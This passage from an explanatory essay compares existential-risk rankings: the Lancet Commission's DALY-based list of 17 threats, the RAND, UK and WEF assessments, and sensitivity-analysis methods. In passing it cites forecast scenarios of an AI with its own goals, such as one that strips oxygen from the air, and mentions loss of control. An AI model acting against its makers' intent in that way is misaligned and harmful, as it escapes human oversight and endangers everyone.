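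| Overall risk | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 5 million |

The remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The later safety study for the Geneva collider combined three arguments: tiny black holes would evaporate, any stable ones would also have to lose their electric charge in an unlikely way, and black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that are still visible. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), likewise recommend combining several methods, after concluding that no existing estimate of extinction risk was based on a rigorous method.

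Humanity's long survival provides a second argument of this kind about asteroids. Suppose the model behind Salotti's estimate of 1 in 300 million per century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if the model is badly wrong, asteroids can't easily pose a greater risk than all natural causes combined, which the *Homo* record limits to about 1 in 8,700 per century. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds at most 1 in 8.7 million, and the overall risk is at most about 1 in 8.5 million. That is 35 times Salotti's figure but still lower than Ord's 1 in 1 million.

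### Whether asteroids and AI belong in one list

Asteroid estimates come largely from data on craters and telescope observations, whereas every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective judgement. Someone could reasonably conclude that the two kinds of estimate measure different things, and that ranking them together makes the opinions look more precise than they are.

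*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar contrast between AI and the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster before the 1986 launch. It argues that the two cases differ only in degree, because the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The threats here also differ only in degree. The asteroid figure requires a judgement about who would survive, and the nuclear chain combines fire simulations with guesses about politicians. A government with one budget also has to compare the threats, even if it never writes down a ranking.

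Asteroid and AI risks can share a list if their probabilities are estimated on the same basis. A published asteroid figure is often the risk assuming the model is sound, while a superforecaster usually adjusts her AI figure for doubts about the arguments. For example, if an argument implies a 10% risk from AI, and she thinks it has a 50% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, her estimate is about 5%. Allowing for model error halves her AI figure, but it multiplied the asteroid figure by up to 35. Comparing the adjusted AI figure with the unadjusted asteroid figure therefore makes AI look too dangerous relative to asteroids.

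The correction changes the gap between AI and asteroids but not their order, because the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is still about 30,000 times the corrected ceiling for asteroids. Their figure for AI is only five times their figure for nuclear weapons, however, and the soot dispute alone changed the result of the nuclear chain by a factor of 18.

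## How the Lancet Commission and government bodies turned probabilities into lists

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health put AI and nuclear war on the same list as smoking and high blood pressure. Its estimates for smoking and blood pressure come from decades of health records, while its estimates of the probability of human extinction come from forecasters' opinions. To compare them, it converted both into years of healthy life.

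### From three threats to seventeen

The project began with a conversation between Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington; Natalia Kanem, then head of the United Nations Population Fund; and Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*. In an interview, Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalls that people were worrying about pandemics, climate change and, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, war. The three wondered whether there were other threats. When IHME (2022) announced the Commission, it also named ageing populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance, and left room for others. The announcement did not mention AI, but Murray says it was under discussion from early on and that "there was a lot of giggling" about it.

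The Commission had 35 experts, according to *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году. Нас поджидают 17 фатальных угроз* (2026), a Russian translation of Die Welt's report. They examined hundreds of candidate threats with the help of an IHME analysis of 204 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). Seventeen made the list because they endanger a great deal of health between 2025 and 2100 and governments, funders or industry have a realistic way of reducing them.

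The unit of comparison is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A death that comes 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Living for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two. Kanem said at the launch in Berlin that COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs.

The Commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top because they could cause human extinction by 2100. The middle tier contains 15 "major catastrophic threats", each with a burden of more than 1 billion DALYs, and the bottom tier contains everything else that harms health. News reports give the avoidable burden for seven of the 17 threats in the top two tiers.

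| Threat | Class | Avoidable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | Major catastrophic | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Major catastrophic | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | Major catastrophic | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | Extinction potential | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | Extinction potential | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | Major catastrophic | 1.89 billion |
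| Collapse of international health aid | Major catastrophic | up to 1.5 billion |

The other ten are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

Malicious AI and nuclear conflict top the pyramid even though obesity has more than twice the avoidable burden of either. If the Commission had sorted all 17 threats by DALYs, malicious AI would rank fourth at best, since Dockrill reports that education and inequality come directly after obesity among the other 15. The Commission therefore sorted twice, first by whether a threat could end humanity and then, among the rest, by avoidable burden.

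There is a good argument for the separate class. DALYs count only the years lost by people who exist, so if everyone died in 2090, the generations who would have followed would add nothing to the total. Anyone who thinks their absence matters needs some way to show that extinction is worse than its DALY total. But if the possibility of extinction is enough to put a threat above obesity, asteroids belong in the top class too, and the Commission left them out as too improbable. So the top class must have a minimum probability, and the Commission's choice of that minimum affects the list as much as any of the DALY estimates.

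### Whether forecasters were asked about malicious AI

The Commission's report gives the odds of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Anderson traces both figures to the XPT, whose forecasts were four years old by then, and where the superforecasters' figure was 0.38% before rounding. Anderson contrasts these figures with an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is one person's estimate, so it can't simply replace a panel's median.

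The XPT's question covered extinction caused by AI in general. Some of the teams' scenarios involved a system with its own goals, such as the one that removes oxygen from the air to stop corrosion. At the launch, Kanem described the Commission's category as the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons, in which people are the attackers. Murray made the same distinction in June. He discussed bioweapons first, then listed "loss of control" and the manipulation of systems such as hospitals as other dangers, and said the really hard one was alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Unless "malicious AI" also covers an AI that acts against its makers, some of the 0.4% and the 3% comes from a threat that isn't on the Commission's list.

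The XPT's other questions give a rough idea of how much its AI figures may overstate the risk from malicious AI. Extinction by a virus designed with AI would also count as extinction from an engineered pathogen, so it can't be more probable than extinction from engineered pathogens of every kind. The superforecasters put that broader risk at 0.01%, 38 times lower than their figure for AI. The experts put it at roughly 1.4%, about half of their 3% for AI. The Commission's category includes other kinds of misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure, and forecasters in 2022 may not have been thinking about viruses designed by AI. Still, if bioweapons are the main route, the experts' 3% is perhaps double what it should be for malicious AI, and the superforecasters' 0.4% could be far too high.

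The list also has no row for viruses engineered without AI, which fit neither the row for naturally occurring pandemics nor the one for malicious AI. This is a large omission, because Ord ranked engineered pandemics joint second among all existential risks.

### Turning a small chance of extinction into DALYs

The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives the measure as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. "Amenable" means policy could prevent the loss, and "expected" means the analysts weight harm by its probability. Europa Press reports that, on this basis, preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 healthy years per death.

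An expected death toll doesn't show whether a threat is likely to kill everyone. A 1.7% chance that all 8 billion people die gives about 133 million expected deaths, and so does a 17% chance that a tenth of them die. Most of the expected deaths from nuclear war probably come from wars that leave survivors. The XPT experts' 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons would produce only 44 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.074% would produce 6 million. If the Commission used similar odds, wars with survivors account for at least two-thirds of the expected deaths and most of the DALYs it assigns to nuclear conflict, which is at the top of its pyramid because it could end humanity.

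Several combinations of inputs would give the figure of 10.4 billion healthy years lost to malicious AI. At 70 healthy years lost per death, it corresponds to a 1.9% chance of extinction. At 50 years per death, it corresponds to 2.6%, which happens to be the difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%. In both cases the result is proportional to the probability, so the experts' estimate gives a result 7.5 times as large as the superforecasters'. Malicious AI would rank above obesity if the 10.4 billion were slightly more than doubled.

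Murray said in June that it "probably" doesn't matter whether the extinction risk from AI is 1%, 5% or 10%, because the danger is real in any case. That is true for the top of the pyramid, where a threat needs only a high enough chance of causing extinction, but the DALY estimate would be ten times as high at 10% as at 1%.

Analysts who count DALYs for an extinction also have to avoid treating the end of disease and injury as a benefit. The Commission's baseline forecast is that disease and injury will cause 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.2 billion a year. If humanity died out in 2050, there would be no disease or injury after that, and about 160 billion DALYs would disappear from the forecast.

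A milder version of the same problem affects education. Dockrill reports that better schooling reduces the projected burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth. A smaller population loses fewer healthy years in total, so part of the 16.1 billion may come from slower growth. Someone who doesn't count smaller families as a health gain would give education a lower figure, though the total doesn't show whether it would fall below inequality's 13.8 billion.

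### Avoidable burden and total burden

For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and defined the avoidable burden as the difference between them. Ranking threats by avoidable burden can produce a very different order from ranking them by total burden. For example, if threat A would cause 30 billion DALYs on current trends, 29 billion at best and 31 billion at worst, while threat B would cause 10 billion on current trends, 4 billion at best and 16 billion at worst, then A's total burden on current trends is three times B's, but its avoidable burden is 2 billion DALYs, compared with 12 billion for B.

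Back pain is a large burden, but little of it can be avoided. Murray says that back and neck pain increase as the world ages and that doctors don't have much to offer for them. Neither is among the 17. Limited treatment is a sensible reason for a health minister to leave them off a list of spending priorities, but a reader who wants to know what will cause the most suffering this century needs the total burden.

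The avoidable burden also depends on how far apart the two futures are. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C. If harm rose in proportion to temperature, comparing 2°C with 3°C would give about 0.7 billion DALYs instead of 1.89 billion, and climate change would drop out of the major catastrophic class. It would need a gap of about 1.4°C to stay in that class.

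The upper end is quite extreme. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, puts the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, although Congress had asked for an assessment of only the next 30 years. According to Europa Press, the climate figure is the difference between the two futures, whereas the AI and nuclear figures also account for the probability of the disaster. Multiplying the Commission's 1.89 billion by the probability of the hotter future would have kept climate change above 1 billion only if that probability was more than 53%.

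Other choices lower the climate change estimate. The estimate covers direct harms that researchers can already measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution, but leaves out drought, displacement and mental illness. The AI estimate includes no measured harms. Cremer and Kemp objected to a similar contrast in earlier rankings. A higher estimate for climate change could move it up several places, but the news reports don't support any particular figure.

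### The line at one billion and the line at 2100

The threshold of a billion DALYs is a round number, equal to the health loss from about two COVID-19 pandemics. Of the seven threats with reported figures, climate change and the collapse of health aid are less than a billion above it, so a threshold of 2 billion would have put both in the bottom level of the pyramid.

Accounts of the launch also differ about what has to exceed the threshold. Kanem said each of the 15 would cause a billion DALYs "in the reference scenario", meaning the future the models consider most likely. Dockrill describes a billion *avoidable* DALYs. In the example above, A and B pass both tests. But a threat that causes 5 billion DALYs on current trends, of which only half a billion are avoidable, passes Kanem's test and fails Dockrill's. A threat that causes half a billion on current trends but 2 billion in its worst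 future could fail Kanem's test and pass Dockrill's. The choice of test matters most for rare but severe threats, which may add very few DALYs to the most likely future.

Murray recalls "almost philosophical debates" about whether to look as far ahead as 2100. The climate scientists settled them by pointing out that carbon emitted today will have effects for two or three hundred years. But a count that stops in 2100 leaves out most of those years, and with them much of the harm from climate change, the threat that justified the long horizon. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) goes further and calls climate breakdown a real extinction risk in later centuries. If Cribb is right, a list that ran to 2300 would need a third threat in its top class. However, he is a commentator on the Commission's work, and the XPT has no comparable estimate for climate change.

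The word "catastrophic" adds to the confusion. In June, Murray said that climate change was a serious risk but "not a catastrophic risk of the century", to reassure young people who fear the world will become too hot to live in. In October, the Commission he co-chairs listed climate change among the major catastrophic threats. Both statements can be true because the Commission's threshold for a catastrophe is two COVID-19 pandemics spread over 75 years, which is far less severe than an uninhabitable planet.

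### One death under several threats

The Commission estimated the burden of each threat separately. For example, a man who left school at twelve, smokes, is obese and has high blood pressure might die of a stroke 25 years early. If better schooling, quitting smoking, losing weight or taking blood pressure pills would each have saved him, his 25 years count under all four threats. Adding the threats together would count those 25 years as 100, which is why Dockrill warns that the totals can't be added.

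The rows also describe different stages of the same illness. Murray expects diabetes to become the world's leading cause of health loss by the end of the century, but it isn't one of the 17 threats. Much of its burden presumably appears under obesity. A list of diseases would rank diabetes near the top and omit obesity, while a list of social causes might attribute much of the same harm to poverty.

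Overlap can affect the order in which a government should act. Suppose education and income inequality share 5 billion DALYs, because people with more schooling earn more. A government that has already dealt with education can gain only 8.8 billion more by dealing with inequality, which is less than the 10.4 billion for malicious AI. Any overlap above 3.4 billion would put malicious AI ahead of inequality.

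### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and mirror life

The Commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction but judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. RAND's figures allow a rough check for asteroids. Willis and colleagues estimate that asteroids about 3 kilometres wide hit Earth once every 10 million years on average, so the chance of an impact in 75 years is about 7.5 in a million. Even if the impact killed all 8 billion people, at a loss of 70 healthy years each, the expected loss would be about 4 million DALYs, less than a two-hundredth of the Commission's threshold. Leaving asteroids out is therefore easy to defend.

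Supervolcanoes are a closer call. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.5% over 75 years, which is higher than the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI. But an eruption is much less likely to kill everyone. To reach a billion expected DALYs, a typical supereruption would have to kill nearly 3 billion people, which few researchers expect. The RAND team also knew of no credible way to prevent an eruption, so much of the harm might not count as avoidable. Supervolcanoes would probably miss the list by either test, but because of their likely effects and how little anyone could do about them, not because eruptions are so rare.

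The Commission left out mirror life for a different reason, which was that it thought it was too early to put a number on the danger. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and almost all life uses the same versions. Synthetic biologists might one day build bacteria from the mirror-image versions, and immune systems might have no defence against them. Nobody has built one yet. Murray says someone told him after a talk that mirror life should have been included. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a Washington think tank's podcast, reports the same exclusion and calls malicious AI a "wildcard" that has to be taken into account.

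It is hard to see why AI belongs on the list and mirror life doesn't. Nobody has used either to kill millions of people, and estimates of the chance that someone will use AI to do so are guesses. One difference is that forecasters had already published numbers for AI when the Commission went looking for them, but none as prominent for mirror life. Leaving out a threat because no one can quantify it is honest if readers know the reason. But readers of the finished list can't tell a threat that nobody could estimate from one that the experts judged negligible.

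### Three lists with no row for extinction

Other bodies have avoided some of these problems by ordering something else. RAND's assessment covers six threats that the US Congress specified. The UK government's 2025 National Risk Register places about 90 risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveys more than 1,300 experts and leaders on how severe they expect various risks to be.

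| | What puts threats in order | Period | Where extinction goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission | Extinction potential, then avoidable DALYs | 2025 to 2100 | A class of its own |
| RAND | No overall order; a chart of evidence quality and geographic extent | 30 years | In the descriptions of some threats |
| UK register | Bands of likelihood and impact | 2 or 5 years | In the same band as anything that kills over 1,000 people |
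| World Economic Forum | Average severity scores | 2 and 10 years | No separate question |

### RAND's assessment for the US government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND did the assessment for them, which covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In RAND's assessment, Willis and colleagues write that a large asteroid or the ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction, and that AI could lead to "human disempowerment". They don't rank the six risks.

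The report has a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", and its estimates of likelihood would be hard to turn into a ranking. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, it gives the average time between events. For nuclear war, it reports that published estimates of the chance of one this century range from negligible to more than 80%. It calls the likelihood for AI "deeply uncertain" and gives no number. A ranking based on these estimates could put nuclear war anywhere from first to last, and could not place AI at all.

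The team's chart shows how good the evidence is for each threat and how much of the world the threat would affect. The team split several threats, placing natural pandemics separately from deliberate ones, and AI that worsens existing dangers separately from artificial general intelligence that pursues the wrong goals. It placed them by judgement and describes the chart as qualitative.

Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, and paying for research or choosing strategies that can change as people learn more where it is weak. This is useful advice, but an official with a fixed budget still needs some idea of how likely each threat is to decide how much to spend on it. The team also expects the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade, and the other four to rise, though they can't tell by how much for AI.

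### The UK's grid

The National Risk Register is for organisations that plan for emergencies, such as local councils and hospitals. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out the most extreme and improbable versions. They then estimate how much damage that scenario would do and how likely it is, within two years for attacks and within five years for accidents and natural hazards. They rate both on scales with five bands. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000.

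A pandemic is in the top impact band, with a likelihood between 5% and 25%. Human extinction would be in the same impact band, because that band has no upper limit. The XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, comes to about 0.19% in five years, which is in the lowest likelihood band. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.02%, which is in the same band. The grid would therefore not show the difference between the two groups' estimates, and it would put human extinction in the same cell as any accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people.

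With about 90 risks in 25 cells, some risks must tie. Some readers of such grids rank the cells by multiplying the two band numbers, but the resulting scores can be badly misleading about expected deaths. A 2% chance of killing 100 people is in the third band on both scales, so it scores 9. A 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people is in the first band for likelihood and the fifth for impact, so it scores 5, even though the expected number of deaths is two in both cases. A 0.1% chance of killing the whole population of the UK, about 69 million people, also scores 5, although the expected number of deaths is 69,000.

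None of this is a serious fault in a register meant for emergency planning, since a council can prepare for a pandemic but not for the aftermath of extinction. But the register is not evidence that the government considers extinction unlikely. The government deals with slower dangers mainly in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). These include climate change and antimicrobial resistance, two of the Lancet Commission's 17 threats.

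### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum asks respondents to score 33 risks from 1 to 7 for their likely severity over the next two years and over the next ten, then ranks the averages. It doesn't ask for probabilities, so respondents have to combine how likely a risk is with how bad it would be, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A respondent may give a risk a 5 because they think it is nearly certain and fairly harmful, or because they think it is improbable but terrible.

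The scale also stops at 7, which limits how severely respondents can rate a threat. Suppose nine people give threat A a 3 and the tenth gives it a 7 because she thinks it could kill everyone. A averages 3.4, so it ranks below threat B if all ten give B a 4. If respondents estimated probabilities and deaths instead, one well-founded fear of extinction could outweigh nine mild opinions, but here it adds only 0.4 to the average. The survey has no separate item for extinction, and it combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in a single row, so readers can't tell whether respondents are more worried about engineered viruses or nuclear war.

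In the 2026 report, the top risk over two years is geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and investment controls by countries against each other. Over ten years it is extreme weather, followed by biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's systems. Adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over two years and fifth over ten, though the same people scored both periods. The XPT's list of threats was too short for any of them to move 25 places.

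## How to test whether a ranking holds up

Anyone who has the inputs to a ranking can test it with sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and assumptions to see how much the order changes. Statisticians developed most of the methods to test rankings of countries, schools and hospitals, but they also work for rankings of threats. The simple ones can be done on a pocket calculator, while the fuller ones need a probability distribution for every input.

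### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the rest the same, and see whether the order changes. This test can miss a reversal that happens only when two inputs change together. For example, the XPT superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Nuclear weapons still rank first if only the AI figure rises by half, to 3.2%, or if only the nuclear figure falls by a third, to 2.67%. If both figures change, AI ranks first, by 3.2% to 2.67%.

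The test misses combinations like this one. With ten inputs, each with a low, middle and high value, an analyst who changes one at a time tries 21 of the 59,049 possible combinations. The result also depends on how big a change she tries, since doubling the AI figure alone would have reversed the order.

### Finding the switch point

The analyst can calculate how far an assumption must change before two risks switch places, rather than choosing a change in advance. On the Lancet Commission's list, for example, the analyst could calculate how likely extinction from AI would have to be for AI to pass obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs.

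Suppose extinction would cost 8 billion people 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion DALYs in all. The superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction from AI then gives an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, and the AI specialists' 3% gives 9.6 billion. AI passes obesity when

p × 320 billion > 23.1 billion

which means p above about 7.2%. That is more than twice the specialists' figure and 18 times the superforecasters'. But some people's estimates are higher, including Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI and the 20% chance of "annihilation" that Anderson quotes from Elon Musk. The switch point moves if extinction costs each person more or fewer years. At 70 years each it is 4.1%, and at 30 years it is 9.6%.

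This calculation is flawed because it compares an expected loss with a gap between two scenarios. Dockrill reports that obesity's 23.1 billion is the difference between its best and worst futures. The 9.6 billion for AI is the whole expected loss, which would be comparable only if the risk were 3% in the worst future and zero in the best. But the specialists gave 3% as their estimate of the actual risk, not the worst case, and no policy is likely to remove the risk completely.

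The World Health Summit's description of the measure applies the same comparison of best and worst to every threat, so a fair test would be

(risk in the worst future − risk in the best future) × 320 billion > 23.1 billion

AI then ranks above obesity if its risk in the worst future is more than 7.2 percentage points higher than in the best. If the risk in the best future is 1%, a 10% risk in the worst makes the difference 28.8 billion DALYs and puts AI ahead, while a 5% risk makes it 12.8 billion and leaves obesity ahead. If the best policies could only halve the risk, it would have to exceed 14.4% in the worst future for AI to rank higher.

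The switch point also depends on whether you count people who would have been born later. One way to count them is to assume the population would otherwise stay at 8 billion and add up every year they would have lived in good health.

| Whose healthy years count | Loss from extinction | Switch point with obesity |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | 320 billion | 7.2% |
| Those people and the next 1,000 years of humanity | 8.3 trillion | 0.28% |
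| Those people and the next million years | 8,000 trillion | about 1 in 350,000 |

Counting a thousand more years is enough to rank AI above obesity, even using the superforecasters' estimate. If we count a million years, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1 million risk from asteroids would mean an expected loss of 8 billion healthy years. Asteroids, which the Commission left out, would then rank above climate change (1.89 billion).

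However, the table counts extinction for a thousand years and obesity only until 2100. If the gap between the best and worst futures for obesity continued at the same yearly rate for a thousand years, it would grow to about 330 billion DALYs, and the switch point would rise from 0.28% to about 4%. Obesity would then stay ahead on both panels' estimates. A reasonable argument for the lower switch point is that people can tackle obesity in any later century but can't undo an extinction, though this argument is about permanence rather than the number of people who count.

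A switch point shows how far an input has to move before the ranking changes. To judge how likely it is that the input's true value lies past that point, the analyst also needs a view of which values are plausible.

### Leaving out a person or a group

An analyst can check whether a result depends on one panelist by recalculating it with each panelist left out in turn. In the earlier panel of five, the fifth member gave threat A 50%. When threats are ranked by mean, A stays ahead of B if any of the first four members is left out, but without the fifth, A's mean falls to 0.28%, below B's 0.75%. When they are ranked by median, B is ahead no matter who is left out.

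One way to test a ranking is to leave out one input at a time and see how much the order changes. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) does this with the indicators it uses to rank countries. Leaving out the share of energy from low-carbon sources moves countries by a combined 34 places, more than leaving out any other indicator. A ranking of existential risks has fewer inputs, but an organiser could leave out one study, model or question in the same way.

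The test can miss two people who share an unusual view. If a sixth panelist also gave A 50%, A would still have the highest mean after either of the two left. The analyst therefore also has to drop whole groups, such as everyone from one institute or everyone who relied on the same book. In the XPT, engineered pathogens rank above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, but they fall below them if the analyst drops the experts and keeps the superforecasters. Users can easily run this sort of test in the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which lets them select any of the reviewers or give some of them more weight.

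A ranking that changes when someone leaves isn't necessarily wrong. The person who left may have been the only one who knew the subject.

### Repeating the ranking under every reasonable choice

An organiser has to choose a definition, a date and a set of categories, and she can test these choices by ranking the threats again for every combination of them. The table below shows the results for nuclear weapons and AI, using the XPT superforecasters' medians. It covers two levels of severity and three dates, with AI counted either as one threat or as three equal parts.

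| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI as one threat | Nuclear first | Nuclear first | Nuclear first |
| Catastrophe, AI in three parts | Nuclear first | Nuclear first | Nuclear first |
| Extinction, AI as one threat | Nuclear first | AI first | AI first |
| Extinction, AI in three parts | Nuclear first | Tie | AI first |

Nuclear weapons come first in eight of the twelve cases. That count depends on which cases the organiser includes, so it doesn't mean there is a two in three chance that nuclear weapons are the bigger danger. Adding cases for 2035 and 2040 would probably increase their majority, while adding cases for 2150 and 2200 would probably put AI first more often.

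The table is more useful for finding out which choices affect the ranking. Splitting AI into three parts never puts nuclear weapons ahead where AI led before, and it produces only one tie. Severity and date matter much more, but changing either one changes the question. For extinction by 2100, only two of the twelve cases are relevant, and AI leads in both.

Organisations that publish country indices run similar checks. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks jurisdictions by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, quotes the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that without such checks an index can be "constructed to tell any story". The top two jurisdictions (the United Kingdom and the European Union) and the bottom two (Russia and Turkey) kept their places under every set of weights tested. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean moved jurisdictions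 by about one place on average, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th because it had scored only 5 in one category.

Publishers often sum up such checks in one number. A common one is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order. Another, which *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025) takes from guidelines by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the average number of places that each item moves:

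average shift = (1 ÷ M) × sum of |old rank − new rank| over all M items

Neither number is much help for telling which threat comes first. If the top two of the Commission's 17 threats swapped places and nothing else moved, the rank correlation would be 0.998 and the average shift would be 0.12 places. Both results would look excellent even though a different threat would now rank first.

### The chance that one threat outranks another

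The tests so far show only whether the order changes. An analyst who can state how uncertain she is about each threat's probability can also calculate the chance that one threat really belongs above another.

Suppose her uncertainty about each probability is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Let μ be the centre of each curve and σ its spread, and let ρ be the correlation between the two, which is positive if being too low about one threat usually goes with being too low about the other. Then

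P(A above B) = Φ((μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The top of the fraction is the gap between the threats, and the bottom is the uncertainty about that gap.

For example, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The base-10 logarithms of these percentages are −0.42 and −1.13, a gap of 0.71. If the spread is 1.5 orders of magnitude for AI and 1 for nuclear weapons, about two-thirds of the AI curve lies within a factor of 32 of its median, and about two-thirds of the nuclear curve lies within a factor of 10.

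| Correlation | Uncertainty about the gap | Gap ÷ uncertainty | Chance that AI is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | √(2.25 + 1) = 1.80 | 0.39 | 65% |
| ρ = 0.6 | √(2.25 + 1 − 1.8) = 1.20 | 0.59 | 72% |

AI's median is five times the nuclear one, but with these spreads there is still about a one in three chance that the order is wrong. With no correlation, AI's median would have to be about 900 times the nuclear one for the analyst to be 95% sure of the order. A positive correlation reduces the gap needed, because errors that affect both threats, such as general pessimism, mostly don't change the order.

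The answer depends on the spreads assumed here. The log-normal curve also fits a threat as uncertain as AI only roughly, because about 5% of the AI curve lies above a probability of 100%. That makes little difference to the order, since a nuclear risk is hardly ever that high, but it would invalidate any average calculated from the curve. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* avoids this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, which can't produce a probability above 100%.

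### Simulating the ranks

With more than two threats, the easiest method is Monte Carlo simulation, the kind of repeated random drawing that modellers use for chains of steps. In each run, a computer draws a probability for every threat and sorts the threats. Suppose engineered pathogens join the list with the superforecasters' median of 0.01% and a spread of one order of magnitude, and all three threats are independent. After enough runs, the shares settle at about these values:

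| | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Nuclear weapons | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| Engineered pathogens | 9% | 28% | 63% |

Each threat's most common rank in the runs matches its rank on the published list. But the complete order, with AI first, nuclear weapons second and pathogens third, appears in only about 43% of the runs. Although it is the most likely of the six possible orders, it is more likely to be wrong than right. For a list of eleven threats like Ord's, the chance of getting every rank right would usually be much lower.

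The computer can pick methods at random as well as numbers. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* credits this approach to Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005). For a list of threats, each run might use the mean or the median estimate, from either the experts or the superforecasters. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) reports 1,000 such runs for a ranking of 185 economies, with random changes to the weights, the data and the method of putting indicators on a common scale. The range containing 95% of an economy's ranks was 12 places wide on average and 37 at most. Ranks varied most in the middle of the list, as in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, because the scores there are close together.

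That pattern may not hold for threats. In the 2008 survey, the scores were closest at the top, with nanotechnology weapons and AI at 5% each and war at 4%. The natural pandemic was near the bottom at 0.05%, a tenth of the score of the threat above it. A small change in the answers could therefore change which threat ranked first more easily than it could move the natural pandemic up a place.

Ranking risks by the median result of a simulation can also give a misleading order. When *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* increases the uncertainty in each of Carlsmith's six steps, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes.

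The effect reverses if the modeller frames the argument the other way. Suppose she assumes that catastrophe will happen unless people solve six problems, and multiplies the chances of solving each. Adding uncertainty now lowers the median chance of survival, so AI looks more dangerous. The direction of the shift depends only on how she arranged the steps, so neither shift is a good reason to change AI's rank. Using the mean avoids this problem, as long as the added uncertainty leaves each step's average unchanged and the steps are independent.

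A simulation also tests only the uncertainties that the analyst includes in it. If every distribution comes from the same mistaken model, the ranking may hardly change over ten thousand runs and still be wrong.

### Which input causes the uncertainty

After a simulation, the next thing to find out is which inputs are responsible for the changes in order. Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a result among its inputs. Let Y be the result and X one input. There are two indices for each input:

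first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned every other input but not X. The difference between them comes from interactions between X and other inputs.

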